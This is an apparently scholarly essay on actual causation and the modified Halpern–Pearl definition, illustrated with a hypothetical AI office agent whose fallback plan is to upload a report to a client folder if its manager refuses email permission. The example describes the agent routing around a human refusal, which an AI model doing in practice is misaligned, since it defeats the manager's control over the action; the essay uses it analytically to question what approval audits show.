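# When a human approves what an AI agent would have done anyway: the Halpern–Pearl verdict on preempted fallback plans

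## An approval that arrives before the agent's fallback plan is needed

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. "This spark caused this fire" is a claim about actual causation, unlike the general claim that "sparks cause fires". Most modern definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The standard difficulty for that comparison is preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome but a backup would have brought about the same outcome without it. This can happen when a human approves an AI agent's request for permission and the agent was ready to go ahead by another route if refused.

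Suppose an office's AI agent has prepared a monthly report for a client. The report is correct and due, and the agent asks the manager for permission to email it. The agent can also upload files, without anyone's permission, to a folder the firm shares with the client. If the manager refuses the email, the agent will upload the report there. The manager approves, so the agent emails the report and never uploads it to the folder. The client has the report a minute later.

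The agent's fallback plan is its readiness to use the folder if the manager refuses. The upload is separate from this plan and never happens.

### The story as equations

Four variables are enough to describe the office, each with the value 1 or 0:

- A = 1 if the manager approves, 0 if she refuses.
- K = 1 if the agent keeps a fallback plan, 0 if it has none.
- F = 1 if the agent carries out the fallback by uploading the report, 0 if it does not.
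- E = 1 if the action happens, meaning that the client gets the report by either route, 0 if not.

A structural equation is a rule that fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. The office needs two:

F = K ∧ ¬A

E = A ∨ F

∧, ¬ and ∨ mean "and", "not" and "or". So the agent uploads the report exactly when it has a fallback plan and lacks approval. The client gets the report exactly when the manager approves or the agent uploads it. The equation for E holds only if the agent sends every email the manager approves and both routes work.

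These equations run in only one direction. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, points out that a rule setting X to U + Y does not also set Y to X − U. Likewise, E = A ∨ F does not let us reason from a missing report back to a refusal. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, treats each equation as a set of "if" statements, one for every combination of values on the right-hand side. E = A ∨ F therefore contains four statements. One is that the client gets nothing if the manager refuses and the agent does not upload.

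Hitchcock's rules for building models don't allow a single route variable with "email" and "folder" as its two values. Two values of one variable should be logically incompatible, but a report could go out both ways. Here the upload doesn't happen because the approval stops the agent from starting it, and a single route variable would not show that.

Facts outside the model, such as why the manager approved or refused and how the agent came to have its plan, determine the values of A and K. These facts make up the context. In the approval context, A = 1 and K = 1, so F = 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0 and E = 1 ∨ 0 = 1. In the refusal context, A = 0 and K = 1, so F = 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1 and E = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. In the table's other two contexts, the agent has no fallback plan.

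| Context | A | K | F | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval, no fallback plan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal, no fallback plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Intervening on a variable means setting its value by hand, removing the equation that normally determines it, and solving the other equations as usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it changes the flame, and therefore how well the meat cooks, but doesn't move the gas knob. The notation do(A=0) means setting the approval to 0 by intervention. No equation in the office model determines A, so do(A=0) in the approval context gives the same values as the refusal context. But the refusal context describes a day on which the manager refuses, whereas do(A=0) is used to ask a counterfactual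 question about the day she approved.

### The but-for test

In law, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Halpern's formal version requires that the event and the outcome both occurred, and that an intervention setting the candidate cause to some other value would have prevented the outcome.

The human approves and the client gets the report, so A = 1 and E = 1. The only other value of A is 0. Under do(A=0), the agent uploads the report, F becomes 1 and E stays at 1. The approval is therefore not a but-for cause of the client's getting the report.

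The fallback plan fails the test too. Under do(K=0), the manager has still approved, F is still 0 and E is still 1. The client gets nothing only under do(A=0, K=0), which removes both the approval and the plan. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) calls such a pair redundant causes, because each would have been enough without the other and the outcome needed at least one of them. Lewis was writing about events, so strictly the redundant cause is the agent's adoption of the plan. With K at 1, the office equations reduce to F = ¬A and E = A ∨ F, which, apart from the letters, is the model Hitchcock gives for a textbook case of preemption.

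If causation were nothing more than but-for dependence, then neither the approval nor the fallback plan caused the client to get the report.

### Lewis's chain from the approval to the report

That conclusion is hard to accept, because we know how the report got there. The manager approved, the agent sent an email because she had approved, and the email arrived. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) describes a prince who smashes a jar with a cannonball while the sultan's mother stands by with another, certain to smash the jar if he fails. His throw still broke the jar. Strevens holds that people judge causes this way, and that a backup does not make the event that preempted it any less of a cause.

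The modern treatment of the problem begins with the philosopher David Lewis. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) took Hume's remark that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed" as a definition of causal dependence between actual events. He thought causation was broader than this, and defined it through chains of dependence. If a second event depends on a first, and a third depends on the second, then the first is a cause of the third, even if something else would have produced the third without the first.

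In the office example, a two-step chain runs from the approval to the report's arrival through the email. The email depends on the approval, because without the approval there would have been no email. The arrival depends on the email, because if the email were removed while already on its way, nothing would reach the client. The manager has approved, so A would still be 1 and F would still be 0. No such chain starts from the fallback plan, since the agent never did anything under it.

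For Lewis, to suppose the email absent is to suppose that the approval occurred but somehow failed to produce it. The approval would still have kept the fallback from starting. This answers the objection that the email would have been absent only because the manager refused, in which case the agent would have uploaded the report. That objection reasons from the missing email back to its cause, which Lewis rejected. Interventions also rule out this reasoning, because setting a variable by hand doesn't change its causes.

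The answer holds only because this agent turns to the folder after a refusal. If the agent also checked for delivery and uploaded the report whenever an email went missing, the second link would fail, because the client would get the report even without the email.

Lewis's solution also has the drawback of making causation transitive by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a well-known counterexample from Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and walks on because he ducked. It sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to walk on, but Lewis accepted that it did. Others prefer to give up transitivity. They can still count the approval as a cause, because Halpern's modified definition of 2015 does so without using chains. Hitchcock observes that people see causation much more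 readily in preemption than in stories like the hiker's, which suggests that the judgement about preemption never rested on transitivity.

Not everyone accepts that judgement. J. L. Mackie considered two men who commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have ordered others to commit. He denied that their act caused the outcome and, Strevens reports, called it only a "producing cause". Strevens replies that this label means almost nothing, because it applies to anything that physically influences exactly how an outcome unfolds, even a bystander's gravitational pull. He adds that Mackie could have accepted the act as a cause under his own theory. On that theory, a cause is a necessary part of some set of true conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, and the approval is a necessary part of such a set when the set omits the fallback plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists a more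 recent dissenter, Robert Northcott, who argued in 2021 that preemption gives no reason to separate causation from but-for dependence.

### When the fallback starts, and when it finishes

The office story is a case of early preemption because the approval stops the fallback before it starts. Small changes to the agent's behaviour produce two other kinds of case, and philosophers are much less sure about those.

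Suppose the agent does not wait for an answer. As soon as it asks for approval, it starts a slow upload to the folder that will put the report in front of the client at 10:20. It will cancel the upload only when it gets a delivery receipt for an email. The manager approves, the email arrives at 10:01, and the agent cancels the upload. This is late preemption, in which both processes start and one finishes first. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been.

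The approval again looks like the cause, but Lewis's chain can't show that it is. If the email had been lost on the way, there would have been no receipt, the upload would have continued, and the client would have had the report at 10:20. The report's arrival doesn't depend on any event between the approval and the arrival. Lewis's *Postscripts* treat such cases as a serious problem for his 1973 theory because they are so ordinary. In *Causation as Influence*, he explained that he had come to prefer the name "late cutting" for them.

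Late preemption also needs a more careful model. If a single variable records whether the client ever gets the report, the equations cannot show that the email delivered it before the upload could. Hitchcock's remedy, applied to the office example, is to use one variable for whether the client has the report at 10:05 and another for whether the client has it at 10:30. The first variable depends only on the email. The second is 1 if the upload finishes or if the client already had the report at 10:05.

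In symmetric overdetermination, neither process stops the other. Suppose the agent sends the approved email and also completes an upload, both copies reach the client in the same second, and either would have been enough. Nothing favours one route over the other, so according to the *Postscripts*, both or neither must count as causes. In 1973 Lewis declined to test his theory on such cases because he had no firm opinions about them. Hitchcock reports that most people, though not all, call each of the two events a cause.

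### Whether the report arrives, and by which route

One could try to rescue the but-for test by defining the outcome more narrowly. The client got the report by email at 10:01. An upload would have been a different delivery, at a different time and place, so the email delivery would not have happened without the approval.

Lewis thought this move was a bad general policy. How much an event can change and still be the same event is often a matter of choice. If a singer has laryngitis, saying that the organisers should have postponed the concert can mean the same as saying that they should have cancelled it and put on another. The strictest standard, on which any change of time or manner makes a new event, also counts far too many things as causes. A busy mail server that delayed the email by two seconds would be a cause of the client's getting the report.

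The move correctly shows that the arrival of an email depended on the manager, even though the report would have arrived either way. There is a good case that her approval was a cause of the report's arrival. For someone who wants humans in charge of what agents do, the question is whether calling the approval a cause shows that she controlled whether the client got the report, or only how it got there.

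Lewis wrote in his 1973 paper that I control what happens only if the outcome depends on what I do, and what I do depends on which outcome I want, over a fairly wide range of alternatives. The manager meets the first half of this condition for the route, because approval meant email and refusal would have meant the folder. She does not meet it for E, which is 1 whatever she answers. Lewis's theory can therefore consistently count the approval as a cause of an outcome that the manager did not control. Hitchcock argues that judgements about actual causes serve mainly to settle after the fact whose actions were responsible for an outcome. The equations show which interventions would have changed the outcome, without anyone first having to decide what to call a cause.

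## Why the modified Halpern–Pearl definition calls the approval a cause

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used structural equations to define when an event is a cause. They tightened the definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), and in 2015 Halpern replaced its central clause with a simpler one, which produced the modified definition.

All three versions keep the but-for test and let us hold some of the other variables fixed while we run it. The versions differ in which values we may hold those variables at.

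### The three clauses

Let M be a model, meaning a set of variables with their equations, and let u be the context. The candidate cause is X = x and the outcome is φ. The expression (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in that model and context, and [X ← x′] is another way of writing do(X=x′). Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
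- AC2(aᵐ): there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and a different value x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change X and hold the variables in W at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2(aᵐ).

The m in AC2(aᵐ) stands for "modified". If W is empty, AC2(aᵐ) is the ordinary but-for test. X can be one variable or several, and AC3 matters only when there are several. It rules out any X that includes unnecessary variables. For example, dropping a lit cigarette may cause a forest fire, but "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" does not count as a cause, because the cigarette was enough without the sneeze.

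A witness (W, w, x′) consists of the variables we hold fixed, their values, and the alternative value of the candidate cause. One witness is enough, even if the outcome does not depend on the candidate cause under most choices of W.

### Holding Billy's miss fixed

Halpern illustrates the clauses with the bottle that Suzy's rock shatters just before Billy's gets there. The simplest model has three variables, each 1 or 0: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = ST ∨ BT. The two children are interchangeable in this equation, so nothing in it could make Suzy's throw a cause and Billy's not. The remedy is to add a variable for each rock's hitting the bottle, SH for Suzy's and BH for Billy's:

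SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If we set only ST to 0, Suzy's rock no longer hits, Billy's does, and the bottle shatters anyway. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so we may hold BH at 0 while setting ST to 0. Neither rock then hits, and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw therefore passes AC2(aᵐ), with the witness ({BH}, 0, 0). Billy's throw fails it because, when we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

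The restriction to actual values comes from how people argue about such cases. Someone who blames Suzy and not Billy will point out that her rock hit the bottle and his did not. Halpern concludes that only what actually happened matters, so we may freeze variables only at the values they had. For example, we may not suppose that Billy never threw, because he did throw.

Suzy's throw would count as a cause even if it made no difference to when the outcome occurred. In Halpern and Pearl's example, Joe can't drink his chocolate cocktail on Tuesday night because the bottle is broken. If only Billy had thrown, Joe would have gone without his drink at the same time and in the same way, but Suzy's throw still counts as a cause of his going without.

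### Holding the unused upload fixed

The same reasoning applies to the approval, with the agent's upload in place of Billy's hit. In the approval context, A = 1, K = 1, F = 0 and E = 1.

- AC1 holds, because the manager approved and the client got the report.
- For AC2(aᵐ), let W contain only F, whose actual value is 0, and let the alternative value of A be 0. Intervening on F removes its equation, so the refusal no longer sets off an upload. Then E = A ∨ F = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, and the client gets nothing.
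- AC3 holds, because A = 1 is a single event with no smaller part that could do the work.

The approval is therefore an actual cause of the client's getting the report, with the witness ({F}, 0, 0).

The verdict depends on which variable we hold fixed. The table sets A to 0 in every row and varies only what we hold at its actual value.

| Held at its actual value | F | E |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
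| K = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K = 1 and F = 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we fix only K at 1, the agent still has its plan and responds to the refusal by uploading the report. The outcome changes only when we fix F. So the approval counts as a cause because we hold fixed the fact that the agent did not carry out its fallback. Holding fixed the fact that the agent had a fallback plan is not enough, even though that is also a fact about what happened.

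In the last row, the manager refuses and the agent is ready to use the folder, yet no upload happens. Halpern and Pearl's story about a bombing mission offers a way to understand such cases. Billy, a fighter pilot, shoots down an enemy plane that would have shot down Suzy's bomber, and Suzy destroys her target. A second escort, Hillary, would have shot down the enemy if Billy had not. Hillary never fires, so the variable for her shot has the actual value 0, and holding it at 0 makes Billy's shot a cause of the target's destruction. Halpern and Pearl describe this as a contingency in which Hillary would have failed.

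Holding F at 0 is like supposing that the shared folder was offline that morning. The agent still has its plan, but the plan doesn't work. The test then shows that, given that nothing reached the client through the folder, whether the client got the report depended on the approval. This is consistent with the first row of the table, where a refusal on its own leaves E at 1.

The derivation also works for the agent that uploads the report whenever an email goes missing, the case in which Lewis's chain of dependence fails. Let R = 1 if the email arrives. Then R = A, F = K ∧ ¬R and E = R ∨ F, which are the equations for the two rocks with different letters. If we set A to 0 and hold F at 0, then R = 0 and E = 0, so the approval is still a cause. Halpern and Pearl likewise point out that Suzy's throw causes the shattering even though no chain of dependence connects them.

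### No credit for the fallback plan

The agent's fallback plan guaranteed that the client would get the report whatever the manager answered. Substituting the equation for F into the equation for E gives E = A ∨ (K ∧ ¬A), which is equivalent to A ∨ K, so E = 1 whenever K = 1. Still, the plan gets no causal credit for this guarantee under the modified definition.

The plan fails the but-for test, and holding A, F or both at their actual values doesn't change that, because A stays at 1 and keeps E at 1. Holding E itself at 1 can't make it 0. The plan therefore fails AC2(aᵐ) and is not a cause.

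An event that is not a cause by itself might still be part of a cause, which is Halpern's term for one event in a combination that together meets all three clauses. In his example, a forest burns on a day when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough. If we take away the lightning, the match still burns down the forest, and the model contains no inactive backup that we could hold at 0. The same is true if we take away the match instead. Taking away both prevents the fire, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often turn out to be parts of causes under his definition.

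The approval and the fallback plan resemble another such pair because do(A=0, K=0) leaves the client without the report, but K = 1 is neither a cause nor part of one. The pair meets AC1 and AC2(aᵐ) with nothing held fixed, but it fails AC3 because A = 1 meets those two clauses without K. Any larger combination that includes A = 1 fails AC3 for the same reason. Changing K, alone or with F, leaves the approval in place, so the report still arrives. A combination that includes E = 1 also fails AC3, because the definition trivially counts any event as a cause of itself.

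The plan counts as a cause when the agent uses it. In the refusal context, A = 0, K = 1, F = 1 and E = 1. Without the plan, there would have been no upload and the report would not have arrived, so K = 1 is a but-for cause of its arrival. The refusal is not a cause, because the report would also have arrived after an approval.

When the agent has no fallback plan and the manager approves, A = 1 is a but-for cause. The approval is thus an actual cause whether or not the agent has a fallback plan. A manager who learns only that her approval was a cause can't tell whether a refusal would have kept the report from the client. To find out, she would have to look at the witnesses, because W can be empty if the agent has no plan but must include F if it has one.

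### What the definitions of 2001 and 2005 allowed

The two earlier definitions give the same verdicts on the office but reach them differently. Their second clause begins with AC2(a), a but-for test in which we may set the variables in W to any values, actual or not. We may therefore set K to 0, which means supposing that the agent has no fallback plan. The client then gets the report if the manager approves and gets nothing if she refuses, which shows that the approval is a cause. The modified definition leaves the plan in place and holds fixed only the fact that the agent never carried it out.

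This freedom could make the plan a cause as well. If we suppose that the manager refused, the client gets the report when the agent has a plan and gets nothing when it has none. To prevent this, the earlier definitions add a condition called AC2(b). The outcome must occur when we return the candidate cause to its actual value and keep W at its supposed values, and it must still occur if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Halpern and Pearl intend AC2(b) to admit only contingencies that leave the active causal process alone.

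The approval passes the test because, with A at 1, the client gets the report whatever the values of K and F. The plan fails it because, with K at 1 and A at 0, putting F back to its actual value of 0 makes E = 0. The plan still fails if we move F into W. For the report to be missing without the plan, we would have to set F to 0, and then it would be missing with the plan too.

In its 2001 form, AC2(b) was still too permissive. Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed this with a story about a prisoner and two guns. The prisoner dies if a loader loads the first gun and a shooter fires it, or if a second gunman loads and fires his own. Write L for the loading of the first gun, S for the shooter's firing it, G for the second gunman's loading and firing, and D for the death:

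D = (L ∧ S) ∨ G

In fact, the first gun was loaded (L = 1) but the shooter never fired it (S = 0), and the second gunman killed the prisoner (G = 1). Loading the first gun had nothing to do with the death, yet the 2001 definition makes it a cause. If we suppose that S = 1 and G = 0, the prisoner dies when L = 1 and lives when L = 0. AC2(b) is also satisfied, because D is the only variable left to reset to its actual value.

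The 2005 definition closes this gap by requiring the outcome to occur even if we make only some of the suppositions in W. If we suppose that the second gunman did not fire but leave the shooter as he was, then L = 1, S = 0 and G = 0. The prisoner lives, so the loading is no longer a cause. The modified definition reaches the same verdict in one step, because the second gunman did fire and the prisoner therefore dies whatever the value of L.

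A loaded gun that nobody fires is much like a fallback plan that the agent never uses. The plan fails to count as a cause under the 2001 definition only because the office model contains F, which we can set back to 0. If the prisoner model had a similar variable for whether a shot from the first gun hit him, the 2001 definition would give the right answer about the loader too.

Odd results remained after 2005. Halpern takes one from Livengood, in which the winner of an election gets 17 votes, a rival gets 2 and a third candidate gets none. Under both earlier definitions, each of the rival's two voters is a cause of the winner's victory. To see why, suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the count 9, 2 and 8. If one of the rival's voters then switches to the third candidate, the winner only ties. The modified definition rules out this argument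 because those eight people did not actually vote for the third candidate.

Halpern and Pearl had already considered the restriction to actual values in 2005 and decided against it. They saw that it would make AC2(b) redundant, because if the candidate cause and everything in W have their actual values, we are back in the actual situation, where the outcome occurred. But they believed that some genuine causes can be identified only when other variables take non-actual values. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match would have been enough to start the fire. To show that one man's match was a cause, Halpern and Pearl had to suppose that the other man had not dropped his. Under the modified definition, each match is only part of a cause. Halpern accepts this result and says it arguably has the advantage of distinguishing a fire that needed only one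 match from a fire that needed both.

His paper proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, since W can be empty (Proposition 2.2). It also proves that any event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones (Theorem 2.3). The converse is false. The loader is a cause under the 2001 definition, and the rival's voters are causes under both earlier ones, but none of them is part of a cause under the modified definition.

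The proof of the theorem is short when the cause is a single event, such as the approval, because the same witness works for all three definitions. When the cause combines several events, Halpern picks one and moves the others into W at their changed values. The outcome then depends on the chosen event, as AC2(a) requires. If the outcome still failed to occur after the chosen event was returned to its actual value, changing the other events would have been enough to prevent it, and the original combination would not have been minimal. A similar argument covers the remaining variables in AC2(b). Since the modified definition is the strictest of the three, showing that the approval is a cause under it also shows that the approval is a cause under the other two.

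### How much weight the verdict can bear

Agreement among three related definitions does not show that any of them is correct. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. The evidence for his own definition is mostly examples, so a critic can challenge it with others.

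In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same title, the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour say they think the modified definition handles backups well. In a structure like the office's, it counts the event that preempts the backup as the cause, not the backup's failure to run. They object to its verdict on a case in which a gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in a murder. Everyone shoots at once, and any one shot would have been enough to kill the victim.

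The leader still kills the victim if we take away a follower's shot, but if we take away the leader's participation, the followers don't shoot either and the victim lives. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, and the followers are not even parts of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable unless someone can supply a plausible general principle that separates responsibility from causation. They don't object to the same verdict about a machine in which one jammed component drives another, because replacing the first component would fix the fault.

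Their objection concerns an act that sets off further acts, each sufficient for the outcome. The manager's approval instead keeps the fallback from starting, so the gang case is not direct evidence against the verdict on the approval. It is still a good reason not to treat a list of actual causes as a list of the people responsible.

Researchers still use the definition. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply it to accidents involving AI agents, robots and human supervisors to grade each one's responsibility. The definition is hard to apply to large models because the number of possible sets W doubles with every variable added. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large model. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, found that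 an exhaustive search for causes exceeded a one-hour limit at 17 variables. They replace the search with random sampling, but they start from the modified definition and explain it with an example very similar to the office case.

In an example from Urbaniak and colleagues, a bank checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, because a man with her credit would have failed the check, and the bank would have rejected a woman with good credit without checking it. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, the bank grants the loan. Changing her credit doesn't get her the loan, whichever facts we hold fixed, so only her gender was a cause of the rejection.

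The bank's rules give the same equations as the office example if we leave out the intermediate variable for whether a check takes place. Let A = 1 if the applicant is a woman, K = 1 if the applicant's credit is bad, F = 1 if the applicant fails a check, and E = 1 if the bank rejects the application. Then F = K ∧ ¬A and E = A ∨ F. Alice's gender corresponds to the approval, her bad credit to the fallback plan, and the check she never failed to the upload that never happened.

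The modified definition must therefore treat the two cases alike, and its verdict on Alice is hard to dispute. Someone who accepts that verdict but denies that the approval caused the report's arrival has to find a difference between the cases that these four variables don't capture. One possible difference is how abnormal it would be for this agent to do nothing after a refusal.

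## How the verdict changes with the variables and with what counts as normal

The modified definition gives verdicts relative to a model, and someone has to choose the model's variables. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, remarks that people who disagree about causes are often disagreeing about the model. For example, five models of the same office give three different verdicts on the manager's approval.

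### Five models of one approval

In all five models, the client gets the report whether the human approves or refuses. The models differ only in which events have their own variables.

Model 1 contains only A and E, and the agent's fallback plan is part of the background. With the plan in place, E = 1 whatever the manager answers, and the model has no upload variable to hold fixed, so the approval is not a cause. The plan isn't a cause either, because Halpern's definitions never count background facts as causes, so in this model the report's arrival has no cause except, trivially, itself.

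Model 2 gives the plan a variable but leaves out the upload, so E = A ∨ K. Either the approval or the plan is enough to get the report to the client, so only removing both prevents its arrival. The approval and the plan together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it.

Model 3 is the office model used so far, with F for the upload. Its equations also make E equal to A ∨ K, so models 2 and 3 give the same result for every intervention on the approval and the plan. Model 3 differs only in that F can also be set directly. This change makes the approval a cause rather than part of one, and leaves the plan with no causal role.

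Model 4 has a single variable R for the route the report takes. R is "email" if the manager approves and "folder" if she refuses, and E = 1 on either route. If she had refused, the report would still have arrived, through the folder if we let R change and by email if we hold R at its actual value, so the approval is not a cause.

Model 5 adds a variable C to model 3. C is 1 if the agent sends the email under an approval. The equations are C = A, F = K ∧ ¬A and E = C ∨ F. If we hold F at 0 and set A to 0, then C = 0 and E = 0, so the approval is a cause.

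| Model | Variables | Equations | Approval, when she approves | Refusal, when she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, E | E = 1 for either value of A | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| 2 | A, K, E | E = A ∨ K | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| 3 | A, K, F, E | F = K ∧ ¬A; E = A ∨ F | Cause | Not a cause |
| 4 | A, R, E | R = email if A = 1, folder if A = 0; E = 1 on either route | Not a cause | Not a cause |
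| 5 | A, K, F, C, E | C = A; F = K ∧ ¬A; E = C ∨ F | Cause | Cause |

In Model 4, the approval still isn't a cause by itself after we repair the route variable, R. The original R breaks Hitchcock's rule that the values of one variable must exclude each other. We can fix this by giving R four values (email only, folder only, both, neither) and putting K back into the model. After a refusal, R is then "folder only" if we let it change and "email only" if we hold it fixed, and the client gets the report either way. The approval is now only part of a cause, together with the plan.

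The repaired R carries the same information as C and F in model 5, since "email only" means C = 1 and F = 0. The verdicts differ because two separate variables let us hold the missing upload fixed while the email responds to the refusal, whereas with one variable we must hold both facts fixed or neither. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, object that a single variable for which child's rock hits the bottle rules out independent interventions on the two rocks. This objection still applies after the repair, and it is fair in the office case too, because the firm could take the shared folder offline without changing the email system.

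The choice of values for a variable also matters. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a man comes home to a stuck door that opens only if he pushes hard. A variable with two values, for whether or not he pushes hard, is enough to model this. If any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push.

The approval may also need a third value, because the manager might not reply at all. Suppose the agent waits for her answer and uses the folder only if she explicitly refuses. Silence would then have kept the report from the client. That makes her approval a but-for cause of the report's arrival, since the test requires only one alternative value that prevents the outcome. A manager who hears that her approval was a but-for cause should therefore ask what the alternative was, because a refusal would not have stopped this agent.

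Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to a related effect of choosing which values a variable can take. In the paper's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. The modified definition makes Jane's dose part of a cause if the model lets Julie give only a half or a whole dose, but not part of any cause if Julie could also have given nothing. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal role should depend on options that Julie didn't take.

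### Refusing can be a cause too

In model 3, the manager's refusal is not a cause of the report's arrival. In model 5 it is. When she refuses, A = 0, K = 1, C = 0, F = 1 and E = 1. The agent sends no email, so we may hold C at its actual value of 0. If we now set A to 1, the agent has its approval and does not upload:

F = K ∧ ¬A = 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0

E = C ∨ F = 0 ∨ 0 = 0

If A is set to 1 while C is held at 0, the client gets nothing, so A = 0 is an actual cause of E = 1, with the witness ({C}, 0, 1). The refusal made the agent upload the report. Given that no email went out, whether the client got the report depended on the refusal.

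Supposing that the manager approved and the email failed is no stranger than supposing that she refused and the upload failed, which is the contingency that made the approval a cause. Model 3 can't represent the failed email because its equation for E has the email reach the client whenever the manager approves.

So whenever the agent has its fallback plan, the manager's answer causes the client to get the report, whether she approves or refuses. If "cause" meant "control", a manager who refused would have controlled the delivery by refusing, even though the agent did what her refusal was supposed to prevent. An audit that recorded only whether a human decision was an actual cause of the action would make the same entry for an approval as for a refusal that the agent bypassed.

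If the agent has no fallback plan, the manager's answer is again a cause whichever way it goes, but an approval causes the report to arrive and a refusal causes it not to arrive. The two offices differ in whether her two answers lead to different outcomes. The equations already determine this, and in all five models both answers lead to the same outcome when the plan is in place.

### Halpern's defence of adding a mechanism

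Halpern discusses the step from model 2 to model 3 in terms of his forest fire. Write L for the lightning, MD for the arsonist's dropping the match, and FF for the fire. With FF = L ∨ MD, as in model 2, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. Halpern then adds a variable B for the match's working without lightning:

B = ¬L ∧ MD

FF = L ∨ B

These equations are the same as those of model 3, with the lightning corresponding to the approval, the match to the fallback plan, and B to the upload. The lightning is now a cause, and the match is not part of any cause.

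Halpern calls this a feature of the definition. He argues that including variables for the mechanism in a model suggests that we care about the mechanism. Without the lightning there would still have been a fire, but it would have come about differently. A model that contains only B shows that all we care about in how the fire started is whether lightning was responsible.

On this defence, the approval is a cause for people who care how the report reached the client. That seems right, but a modeller could care about other things. In a fuller version of his example, Halpern uses three variables, for lightning without a match, a match without lightning, and both together. If we hold the first two at 0 and take away the lightning, there is no fire. The same is true if we take away the match instead, so both are causes in this version. Three corresponding variables in the office example would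 make the approval and the fallback plan both causes.

We can also make the plan a cause by adding just one variable. Let N = 1 if the agent sends the email with no fallback plan, so that N = A ∧ ¬K and E = K ∨ N. These equations still give the right value of E for every combination of A and K. The agent did have a plan, so N = 0. If we hold N at 0 and remove the plan, the client doesn't get the report. The plan is therefore a cause of the report's arrival, and the approval is not even part of a cause. If we could add a variable for any combination of events we cared about, we could make the approval a cause, the plan a cause, both or neither.

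### Which variables an analyst may include

N breaks a rule from Halpern and Hitchcock that different variables should not stand for logically related events. For example, a model shouldn't have one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly, because she can't say it loudly without saying it. Likewise, N can't be 1 if the agent has a plan. N also doesn't stand for a separate event in the office, since the agent sends the email in the same way with or without a plan.

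The upload, by contrast, is a separate event. It could fail after a refusal because the folder is offline, or happen after an approval because of a bug. An engineer could test what the equations imply about it. Halpern's variable B is more doubtful. If it merely records the combination of a match and no lightning, it breaks the rule, though he also allows readings on which such variables describe something further, such as the intensity of the fire.

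Another reason to include the upload is that it helps show which event was the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock say that to argue that one event rather than another was the cause in a case of preemption, we need a variable whose value depends on which one it was. In a trial over which of two people shot a victim, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered, and in the office it is whether the agent uploaded anything. Dyrkolbotn generalizes this into the principle that an event that looks like a cause should count as one unless some variable gives evidence that something blocked it. F = 0 is good evidence that the fallback plan did not deliver this report.

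An analyst of approvals can therefore justify including the upload variable, F, but the same reasons justify including C. Sending an email is distinct from approving it, can fail, and leaves a record. If she includes F because she cares about the route to the outcome, she has no principled reason to leave out C, and with C in the model, a refusal would also have been a cause.

She might appeal to the simplicity of model 3, but its verdict changes when we add C. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest judging a model by what happens as we add variables. If the verdict stops changing at some model, that is a strong reason to accept that model. Their rule of thumb, which they call only an intuition, is that new variables don't affect verdicts unless they create new paths through the model. Model 3 has a path that model 2 lacks, because the approval also affects the arrival through the upload. Adding C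 to get model 5 creates no new path, since C sits on the existing one from the approval to the arrival, yet it turns the refusal into a cause. The rule of thumb therefore fails here under both the 2005 definition they were using and the modified one.

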